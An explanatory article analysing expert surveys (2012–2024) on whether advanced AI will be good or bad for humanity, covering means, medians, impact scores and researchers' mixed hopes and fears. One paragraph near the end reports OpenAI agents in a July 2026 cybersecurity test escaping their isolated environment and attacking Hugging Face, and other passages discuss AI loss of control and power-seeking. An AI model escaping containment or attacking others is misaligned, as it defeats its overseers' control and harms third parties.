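# How good or bad AI researchers expect advanced AI to be for humanity

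## The question researchers were asked and how to read the answers

Most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced AI to do humanity more good than harm in the long run. Many of them also put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at 5% or more.

That finding comes from a single survey question, which three teams have put to AI researchers since 2012 in nearly the same words. Respondents divide 100% of probability among five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of those still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.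 About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) therefore held both views.

Such percentages are easy to misquote because the surveys' results mix two kinds of number. The 68% is a share of people, whereas the 5% is how likely one person thinks an outcome is. The meaning of an answer also depends on what respondents were asked to assume.

### The wording and its history

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, published the first version of the question in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they sent it to about 550 people and received 170 replies. The recipients were participants in conferences they had organised or hosted, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

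AI Impacts adopted the question in 2016 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI and asked it again in 2022 and 2023. It ran a fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. That round's analysis covers 1,580 respondents, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. In 2019, a separate team put the question to authors from two major machine-learning conferences and to people who had taken part in the 2016 survey, and 373 of them answered it (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

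The wording has hardly changed since 2016. The question asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. It then asks how positive or negative they expect the overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run", and how probable they find each of five outcomes. These are "extremely good" (for example, "rapid growth in human flourishing"), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, "human extinction").

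The five probabilities must add to 100%. Only the two end categories come with an example, so respondents must decide for themselves what belongs in the middle three. In 2012–13 the labels were the same, but the best outcome had no example and the worst was described as "existential catastrophe", a philosopher's term that covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as its extinction. The choice of categories may push people towards certain answers.

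This question is a better source than most others in the 2023 survey because every respondent received it and the software apparently did not let them skip it. AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short. Grace and colleagues received 2,704 answers to this question, compared with between 655 and 1,321 for each question that asked directly about extinction.

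### What HLMI means

In the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. HLMI would therefore exist once machines could do all this work, even if most employers had not yet bought them.

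This is a very demanding standard. A system that wrote most of the world's software but could not wire a house would not meet it, and neither would one that matched human workers at everything but cost more to run.

The other two teams used less demanding definitions. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". For their main sample, Zhang and colleagues defined "human-level" machine intelligence as machines collectively outperforming the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. They kept the stricter 2016 definition for the people they were contacting a second time, which allowed a rough check on whether the definition matters. Views of the long-run impact did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the team pooled them. This gives no reason to think that the changing definition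 drives the answers, but the check is weak because only 84 of the people from 2016 replied, and a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What the question takes for granted

Respondents must assume that HLMI will exist, even if they think it impossible, so their answers are not forecasts that it will. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 respondents (16.5%) ticked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would be 90% likely to exist. The question about impact, two places later, asked them to suppose that it did exist.

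To turn an answer into an overall forecast, a reader would have to multiply it by the chance that HLMI arrives. If a researcher gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing and thinks an extremely bad result would then be 10% likely, her overall probability of catastrophe from HLMI is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. That figure excludes disasters caused by weaker systems. For example, her answer would not cover harm from terrorists using an AI system well short of HLMI to engineer a virus, although AI Impacts asked about that danger elsewhere in its survey.

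The question also doesn't set a date. AI Impacts asks about timing separately, and respondents disagree widely. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and Portfolio reports 2042 for the December 2024 round. Two people may therefore give the same answer about impact while one is thinking of the 2030s and the other of the next century.

The question doesn't define "in the long run". Someone who expects HLMI to bring two decades of mass unemployment and then several centuries of plenty could reasonably put most of their probability on the good outcomes, and the answer wouldn't show the two bad decades. Nor would it show a researcher's alarm about deepfakes or surveillance today if they think societies will eventually cope. The question also concerns humanity as a whole, with no instruction on how to weigh a future that is very good for some people and miserable for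 others.

### One answer worked through

Suppose a researcher gives the five outcomes, from best to worst, probabilities of 25%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%. This answer is invented but unremarkable.

She gives the two good outcomes a total of 55% and the two bad ones 25%, so she is a **net optimist**, someone who gives the good outcomes more probability than the bad ones. A **net pessimist** gives the bad outcomes more. Someone who gives both sides the same amount is neither, so the 32% of respondents in 2023 who were not net optimists were not all net pessimists.

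A respondent counts as a net optimist even if they think good outcomes are only slightly more likely than bad ones. Someone who gives 51% to "on balance good" and 49% to "extremely bad" is a net optimist, though few people would call that outlook optimistic. So is someone who gives 90% to "more or less neutral", 6% to "on balance good" and 4% to "on balance bad", and who apparently thinks HLMI will make little difference either way.

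Our researcher's answer is also a **mixed answer**, because it gives both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a probability above zero. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave mixed answers. They ranged from people who put 1% on each extreme to people who split most of their probability between the two.

The third measure reduces the whole answer to one number, the **impact score**. Zhang and colleagues, who call it the expected value, weight the outcomes from +2 for extremely good down to −2 for extremely bad, multiply each weight by the probability that the respondent gave, and add up the results:

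| Outcome | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 25% | +2 | +0.50 |
| On balance good | 30% | +1 | +0.30 |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 15% | −1 | −0.15 |
| Extremely bad | 10% | −2 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **+0.45** |

A score of 0.45 is slightly less than halfway from neutral to on balance good. For comparison, the median score in the 2019 survey was 0.59.

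The score is useful for comparing groups, but it doesn't show how each researcher divided probability among the five outcomes. A second researcher who gave 45% to "on balance good", 55% to "more or less neutral" and nothing to the other three would also score 0.45, despite seeing no chance of catastrophe. Someone certain that HLMI will change nothing scores zero, as does someone who gives even odds to flourishing and extinction.

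The weights are also a convention. They make an extremely bad outcome only twice as bad as an "on balance bad" one, though many people would consider extinction far worse than that. If an extremely bad outcome were weighted −10 instead of −2, our researcher's score would drop from 0.45 to −0.35, even though her beliefs about the future stayed the same. So a positive score isn't enough to determine whether advanced AI is worth the risk.

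### Means and medians

Survey reports summarise thousands of such answers by giving an average for each outcome, and they use two different averages. The mean is the sum of everyone's figures divided by the number of people. The median is the figure in the middle when all the figures stand in order, so that half of the respondents gave that much or more and half gave that much or less. For 2023 the two look like this:

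| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **75%** |

Each person's answer adds to 100%, so the means do too. The medians add to only 75% because each is calculated separately, and the person with the middle answer for "extremely good" is usually not the person with the middle answer for "extremely bad".

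The median for each of the five outcomes in these surveys is calculated separately, so the five medians together may not match any respondent's view. For example, suppose three respondents gave these percentages, from best outcome to worst: 60-20-10-10-0, 10-50-20-10-10 and 0-10-20-30-40. Each answer adds to 100, but the medians are 10-20-20-10-10, which add to only 70, and none of the three gave that answer. The 2023 medians also do not add to 100%, so no one who followed the instructions could have given them as an answer.

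The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median because a minority of respondents gave that outcome very high probabilities. No one could offset those answers with equally extreme low ones, since a probability cannot go below zero. Müller and Bostrom found the same pattern when they asked about timing. The median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because some people chose very distant years and nobody could choose a year already past. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent, while the mean is needed to see how much probability the whole group puts on an outcome.

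Comparisons between surveys can mislead when they mix means and medians. Müller and Bostrom published means for the five outcomes, including 18% for the worst, whereas the 5% from 2023 is a median. Comparing those two figures makes it look as if fear has fallen by more than two-thirds. The matching 2023 mean is 9%, but even that comparison involves a different mix of people and a differently worded worst case.

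### What the 5% figure means

The best-known number from these surveys, and the one people most often misread, is the 5% probability that the median respondent gave to extremely bad outcomes. It is a typical researcher's estimate of how likely such outcomes are, not the share of researchers who expect them, so it does not mean that "5% of researchers expect extinction".

Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%. The median was still 5% because many people gave exactly that figure. Few respondents expect a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of thinking it more likely than not. The mean was 9%, so fewer than one in five can have given a chance above 50%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance does not expect it in this sense, but may still think the risk intolerable.

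The question gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Some respondents may have had in mind a permanent tyranny, or a world in which people survive but no longer control anything that matters. Grace and colleagues compared the answers with those to separate questions on the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", where the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. They concluded that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined probably involved extinction or disempowerment this severe.

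The separate questions do not assume HLMI, but their results are often quoted alongside the 5% as if they answered the same question. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the latest round. Those figures come from a direct question about extinction or disempowerment, so they cannot be used in place of the bottom row of the table above.

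## What researchers answered from 2012 to 2024

In every survey from 2012 to 2023, the figures for the two good outcomes add up to more than those for the two bad ones. Researchers still gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad", a median probability between 2% and 5% and a mean between 9% and 18%.

Changes in opinion are harder to identify, because the teams surveyed different groups, defined HLMI differently and didn't all publish the same kind of average.

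| Survey | Group surveyed | Answers | Average | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Conference participants, Greek AI association, 100 most-cited authors | Up to 170 | Mean | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| 2016 | Authors at two venues | Up to 352 | Median | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two venues, plus people from the 2016 survey | 373 | Median | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
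| 2022 | Authors at the same two venues | 559 | Median | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 2022 | As above | 559 | Mean | 24% | 26% | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,704 | Median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 2023 | As above | 2,704 | Mean | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | Not available | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The first row comes from Müller and Bostrom, and the 2019 row from Zhang and colleagues. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published the 2016 medians in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* AI Impacts published the figures for the next two rounds on its results pages, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). "Up to" marks the two surveys for which the table gives the total number of participants. In 2016 each respondent received a random selection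 of the questions, so far fewer than 352 may have answered this one.

### Who answered in each round

The respondents in the first row differ most from the rest. Müller and Bostrom recruited many of them through conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Respondents to the later surveys were approached because they had published at leading venues, whether or not they had shown interest in the long-run future.

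In 2016 the survey team invited authors from the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Of the participants, 82% worked in academia. Zhang and colleagues recruited from the same two conferences in 2019. A technical error had left some questions out of part of their survey, so they sent a corrected version, which recipients completed in March 2020.

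AI Impacts surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors again in 2022 but contacted only a random half of them, because it was sharing the list of names with another survey team. In 2023 it contacted all the authors it could find and added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. These changes brought in a wider range of specialties and almost five times as many answers. AI Impacts also offered every participant $50, after a pilot in which payment raised the response rate.

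The field was growing quickly. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors, while AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 in 2022, a random half of its list. The full 2022 list would therefore have been roughly five times as long as the 2016 one, and at most about a fifth of the people on it could have received the earlier survey. No two rows of the table follow the same people over time, so a change between those rounds may reflect the views of newcomers, even if nobody already in the field changed their mind.

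### The lower median for "extremely good"

The clearest change in the medians was for "extremely good", which fell from 20% in 2016 and 2019 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in each of these rounds except 2019. Grace and colleagues conclude that researchers seem to have become "somewhat less optimistic" between 2016 and 2022.

Answers to another survey question support that reading. The share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, according to AI Impacts.

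Between 2016 and 2022, the median probabilities for the two good outcomes and the neutral one fell, while those for the two bad outcomes stayed the same. The medians therefore don't show a shift from good outcomes to bad ones. Each person's probabilities still had to add up to 100%, so the decreases must have been offset by changes that the medians don't show.

Researchers may have come to disagree more. If they all gave the same answer, the five medians would add to 100%. The total tends to drop when people put most of their probability on different outcomes. If five researchers were each certain of a different outcome, every mean would be 20% and every median would be zero. The medians in the table add to 80% for 2016, 75% for 2019, 60% for 2022 and 75% for 2023. The low total for 2022 suggests that respondents disagreed more in that round than in the others about which outcomes were most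 likely.

The table gives medians for 2016, but means would be needed to tell whether the group as a whole had moved probability from the good outcomes to the bad ones. The only earlier mean is from 2012–13, when "extremely good" received 24%, the same as in 2022. Those two groups are too different to show that optimism held steady for a decade, but the match is a reason not to conclude from a halved median that the field became half as optimistic.

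### Less probability on catastrophe in 2023

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years.

These figures are compatible because many respondents choose round numbers, so the median moves in jumps. In 2022, just under half of respondents answered 10% or more. If about a dozen more of the 559 had done so, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. A year later, the share answering 10% or more was well below half, but 58% still answered 5% or more, so the median stayed at 5%. The stable median is therefore weak evidence that views of the worst outcome have been stable.

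From 2022 to 2023, the mean probability of "extremely bad" fell, and most of the difference went to the middle of the scale. The means for "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" each rose by three percentage points, "on balance bad" rose by one, and "extremely good" fell by one. Together, the two extreme outcomes received 38% of the probability in 2022 and 32% in 2023.

Chance differences in who replied are unlikely to explain the fall in the share giving at least 10%. If two groups of this size held the same views, their shares would typically differ by about two percentage points by chance, but these differ by ten. This shows that the two sets of respondents differed, but not that researchers had changed their minds, because AI Impacts had also changed the survey in several ways.

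The most obvious change was the move from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the 2023 participants, had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. But they published a detailed comparison only for forecasts of timing, where the two groups' dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for the automation of every occupation. These results make it less likely that the new venues caused the fall in "extremely bad", but comparing the two groups' answers to the five-outcome question would be a better test.

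A second difference, which has had less attention, is the share of participants who answered this question. In 2022, 559 of 738 did (76%), compared with 2,704 of 2,778 (97%) in 2023. Many people in 2022 evidently gave up before they reached it. If those who continued were more worried about AI than those who dropped out, the 2022 mean was too high and part of the fall isn't real. AI Impacts also lists changes to the order and flow of the questions between the two rounds, and an earlier question can influence how people answer a later one.

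The timing also gives some reason for caution about the apparent decline in fear of catastrophe. The 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about AI's dangers, and its respondents expected HLMI 13 years sooner than those of 2022. The share who wanted more priority for safety research hardly changed. Fear of catastrophe may still have declined, since people can expect a technology sooner and still think it less likely to end in disaster. But a decline that year would be surprising, and the changes to the survey could account for at least some of it.

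### The impact score for 2022 and 2023

The impact score combines these movements in one number. Applying the weights from +2 to −2 to the means gives:

- **2022:** 0.48 + 0.26 − 0.17 − 0.28 = 0.29
- **2023:** 0.46 + 0.29 − 0.18 − 0.18 = 0.39

Both scores are between neutral (0) and on balance good (1), closer to neutral. Because the score is a weighted sum, calculating it from the group's means gives the same result as averaging everyone's individual scores. The published means are rounded to whole percentages, so each score could be off by up to 0.03.

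The rise of 0.10 comes from the lower figure for "extremely bad", since the small changes in the other outcomes cancel out. Researchers barely raised their estimates for the good outcomes, which together received 50% in 2022 and 52% in 2023.

The score also does not reflect the shift in opinion away from both extremes. With the heavier weight of −10 for "extremely bad", both scores would be negative, but the score would still rise, from −0.83 in 2022 to −0.33 in 2023.

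Zhang and colleagues report scores of 0.52 for 2016 and 0.59 for 2019. The 2019 score is a median, whereas the later scores of 0.29 and 0.39 are means, so the apparent halving between 2019 and 2022 is not evidence that optimism fell. The 2016 and 2019 scores can be compared with each other, and Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. If views had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time.

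### How mixing averages creates a false trend

The 18% for the worst outcome in 2012–13 also can't be compared directly with the 5% of 2016, because the first is a mean and the second is a median. In the 2022 survey, the mean of the 559 answers was 14% and the median was 5%. If respondents gave those same answers in two surveys, a chart that used the mean for the first and the median for the second would show concern falling by almost two-thirds.

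The mean probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome was 24% in both 2012–13 and 2022. The 2022 median was 10%, so comparing it with the 2012–13 mean would wrongly suggest a steep decline in optimism.

### Which years can be compared

The mean probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 18% in 2012–13, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. That is a fall by half, but the 2012–13 figure isn't a sound starting point.

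Müller and Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" covers more than human extinction, the example used later, so their respondents could have given it a higher probability without being more worried. They may also have been thinking of more powerful machines. The question was only about HLMI, but it came right after one about how soon HLMI would lead to superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass people in most professions.

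Differences in who was asked probably matter even more, and may explain most of the apparent fall since 2012. In 2012–13, participants in the AGI conferences, the largest group, gave the worst outcome a mean probability of 24%. The most-cited authors gave it 8%, close to the 2023 mean of 9%. Only 29 of those authors replied, so their figure is a rough estimate, but they probably resemble the later respondents more closely than people who chose to attend a conference on AGI do.

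AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 survey's data not directly comparable with its own, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI. Their definition required a machine to beat the typical worker at most paid tasks, rather than everybody at everything. Such a machine sounds less capable of ending humanity, which could help explain why the median for "extremely bad" was 2% that year. Zhang and colleagues' own check on the two definitions was too small to rule that out. Their results are good evidence that most researchers in 2019 expected HLMI to do more good than harm, but poor evidence that fear of catastrophe dipped that year and then returned.

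That leaves two useful comparisons. The first is between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, which used the same definition of HLMI and recruited from the same two conferences, although the field changed greatly in between. The second is between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were about a year apart and have means available, but differed in their venues and in how many participants reached the question.

### The December 2024 round

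A five-outcome result from the December 2024 round was not available. It would be easier to compare with the 2023 result than earlier ones are, because AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at the same six venues. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published there in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

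According to the survey paper, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the venues used to find participants. If so, the survey increasingly misses the people closest to the most advanced systems, and a change in the results could come from their absence rather than from researchers changing their minds.

Press and blog accounts of the round concentrate on the separate question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Examples are Portfolio's article, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site Smartmania, and Hanania's essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which stresses how widely the answers vary. On the general version of that question, the mean answer rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024, and the median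 rose from 5% to 10%. The doubled median exaggerates the change, because 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more in 2023, so a small shift was enough to raise the median to 10%. There is no sign in these answers that fear of the worst outcomes kept falling after 2023.

The newest answers date from December 2024, before the AI advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Smartmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Researchers might have become more fearful after such events, or more hopeful after seeing what newer systems could do, but the surveys in the table were done too early to show either change.

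*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. The two questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed. A researcher may want a slower pace and still expect HLMI to turn out well, perhaps because she thinks the extra time would make a good outcome more likely.

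## The view that researchers take both extremes seriously

Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts surveys, and her colleagues think that few AI researchers are confident optimists or pessimists. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it wrote that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". On this reading, a typical researcher thinks advanced AI could turn out very good or very bad and doesn't know which.

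This view is about what individual researchers believe. It would be false if some researchers saw no chance of a very bad outcome and the rest saw no chance of a very good one, even if the averages were the same.

### Why averages cannot settle it

For example, the members of an undecided group of ten researchers could all give the same answer, while a divided group of ten could have five hopeful members and five fearful ones.

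| Outcome | Undecided group: all ten | Divided group: five hopeful | Divided group: five fearful | Mean of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| On balance good | 20% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 20% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Extremely bad | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The two groups have the same five means, so they also have the same average impact score, 0.40, which is close to the 2023 score of 0.39. Their medians also match here, because the median of an even number of answers is halfway between the middle two. But everyone in the undecided group is a net optimist who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, while nobody in the divided group gives both extremes a probability above zero.

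The real means have the same weakness. They would be the same if 23% of the 2023 respondents had been certain of an extremely good outcome, 29% certain of an on balance good one, and so on for the other three outcomes. The medians rule out that case, since all five would then have been zero, but they don't rule out a less extreme split among respondents.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and 58% saw a real possibility of extremely bad ones. Those shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of participants must hold both views. Some readers have missed this overlap, including the technology news site VentureBeat, which cited both figures and described participants as "close to evenly split" on AI's positive and negative impacts.

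### What individuals answered in 2023

Several of the 2023 figures describe individual answers, so they can be used to test this reading. One is the 64% who gave mixed answers. Grace and colleagues also counted 68.3% as net optimists, and 48.4% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Among the net pessimists, 58.6% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

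The net optimists who gave catastrophe at least 5% were about a third of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484 = 0.331). Subtraction fills in the rest of the table:

| | Extremely bad: 5% or more | Extremely bad: under 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net optimists | 33% | 35% | 68% |
| Everyone else | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| **All respondents** | **58%** | **42%** | **100%** |

Most of the researchers who gave catastrophe a chance of 5% or more were net optimists (33 of every 58), so the field was not split into two opposed camps. A researcher who worries about extinction doesn't necessarily expect AI to do more harm than good.

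General outlook and fear of catastrophe are still related. About 78% of people who were not net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of net optimists.

Grace and colleagues also charted 800 answers picked at random from the 2,704. Each vertical bar represents one person, and its five coloured segments show how that person divided the 100%. The bars are arranged by overall optimism. If the 800 are typical of the whole sample, about 510 of these people put some of their 100% on each extreme, and about 80 put at least 25% on "extremely bad".

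The evidence for Grace's reading is the mixture of colours within each bar. The chart's run from hope to fear isn't evidence, because sorting the bars this way would produce it whatever people answered. Averages alone can't show the mixture either. The total area of each colour equals the group's mean for that outcome, so someone could swap pieces of colour between bars until every mixed answer had become one-sided, without changing any mean.

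*AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) charted answers to this question from the 2016 survey in 355 columns. Three-quarters of the people who agreed to take that survey reached the question. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) charted every answer from 2022 and compared the two years. The share of people who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 50% likely had risen from 3% to 9%. In 2023, only one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

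### How much is doubt and how much is disagreement

The separate questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment give a rough estimate of how much individual researchers are unsure and how much they disagree with each other. In 2023, answers to the general version averaged 16.2%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. If 16.2% of respondents had been certain of catastrophe and the rest certain there would be none, the standard deviation would have been about 37 points.

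For a yes-or-no event, total uncertainty can be measured as P × (1 − P), where P is the mean probability. This is the sum of the variance of the answers (the standard deviation squared), which reflects disagreement, and the average uncertainty within each answer. Disagreement therefore accounts for 0.23² ÷ (0.162 × 0.838), or about 39% of the total. The share is 40% and 43% for the other two versions of the question. It would be 100% if every researcher were certain the event would or wouldn't happen, and 0% if they all gave the same probability.

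So about three-fifths of the uncertainty is doubt within individual answers, which supports Grace's reading. The other two-fifths is disagreement between researchers, enough that "researchers are unsure" would be an incomplete description of the field. This calculation covers only the risk of catastrophe, not hopes for an extremely good outcome.

### Why one person might expect either extreme

It can be consistent to take both very good and very bad outcomes seriously. A technology that could do every job better and more cheaply than people might have very large effects, which could be good or bad. Someone who expects HLMI to be that powerful has a reason to assign less probability to the middle outcomes and more to both extremes.

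Many respondents expect advanced AI to be that powerful. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, such as tenfold, within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on a separate panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". Neither forecast covers whether the effects will be good. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey still gave the neutral outcome about a fifth of the probability, so many evidently think the effects could be modest or could cancel out.

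Whether advanced AI turns out well or badly could depend on whether people keep control of it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the British mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed controllable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), researchers who study doomsday scenarios now worry about an unintended loss of control as AI does more on its own.

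Suppose a researcher thinks people have an 80% chance of keeping control of HLMI. She considers what would follow in each case, then combines the two:

| Outcome | If people keep control (80% likely) | If people lose control (20% likely) | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 35% | 5% | 29% |
| On balance good | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 20% | 12% |
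| Extremely bad | 5% | 50% | 14% |

To get each overall figure, she multiplies the probability of that outcome in each case by the chance of that case, then adds the results. For "extremely bad", that is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 4% + 10% = 14%. The 4% is the risk that people stay in control but use AI to do something terrible, such as setting up a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow.

Overall, she gives a 59% chance to good outcomes and 26% to bad ones, with substantial probability on both extremes. Her answer is mixed mainly because she doesn't know whether people will keep control. If they do, she thinks good outcomes are far more likely than bad ones (70% to 15%), and if they lose it, she reverses those odds.

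Small differences of opinion about control can therefore lead to very different answers. If she thought people had a 95% chance of keeping control, she would put extremely bad outcomes at about 7%. At 50%, she would put them at 27.5%, and good and bad outcomes would be equally likely, at 42.5% each. Two researchers could agree about what would happen in each case and still disagree about whether to be hopeful.

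The same arithmetic applies to some of the alarming estimates in recent news. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate would also depend on how likely he thinks that scenario is and how much risk he thinks would remain with regulation or a slowdown.

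Answers to other questions suggest that many respondents regard control as an open problem. Grace and colleagues asked which traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. Of those who answered, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% thought the systems would often surprise people. The median respondent gave only one of the eleven traits less than an even chance, which was that systems would "take actions to attain power".

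The survey also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system could do exactly what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Some 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. A researcher with these views could reasonably hope for a great deal from HLMI and also fear that people will fail to control it. But the figures describe groups of respondents, so they don't prove that the people who gave mixed answers reasoned this way.

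### How much probability counts as serious

The 64% who gave mixed answers support Grace's reading less than they may seem to, because an answer counts as mixed even if it puts only 1% on each extreme. Someone who gave that answer and put the other 98% on "more or less neutral" would expect HLMI to change very little.

The share of respondents who gave at least 5% to both extremes would be more useful, but the headline figures only place it between 8% and 58%. The median for "extremely good" was 10%, so at least half of respondents gave that outcome 5% or more. Since 57.8% did the same for "extremely bad", at least 7.8% must have done both, and at most 57.8% could have. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could calculate the exact share.

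AI Impacts' word "usually" is also too strong for the net optimists. Slightly more than half of them (51.6%), or 35% of all respondents, gave catastrophe less than a 5% chance.

Researchers who give "extremely bad" less than 5% may or may not be confident optimists, depending on their other answers. One might give 3% to "extremely bad" but 40% to "on balance bad", while another might put almost everything on the good outcomes. The 5% threshold is also a convention, and a researcher who thinks extinction is 3% likely may be very worried about it.

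The claim that few researchers are confident is better supported for pessimists. Net pessimists, who expected more harm than good, were at most 31.7% of the sample, and 41.4% of them gave extremely good outcomes less than a 5% chance. So at most 13% of all respondents were net pessimists who saw little chance of an extremely good outcome.

### Considered judgement or guesswork

A percentage doesn't show how much the person who gave it knows. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads will put the chance of heads at 50%. Someone given a bent coin that nobody has tossed might say 50% too, because she has no idea which side it favours. Similarly, one researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 14% after working through whether people could control advanced AI, while another might give the same figure because she had never thought about it and didn't want to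 rule anything out.

Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. The others know the technology well and may still have thought about these impacts a fair amount, but few can have worked out their estimates long before the survey.

Even people who have thought about the risk from AI for years may have no good way to measure it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. But he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

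One way to check for considered judgement is to ask the same question in different words and compare the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction: the five-outcome question and one of three more direct questions. The medians were all 5% or 10%, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that the finding is robust.

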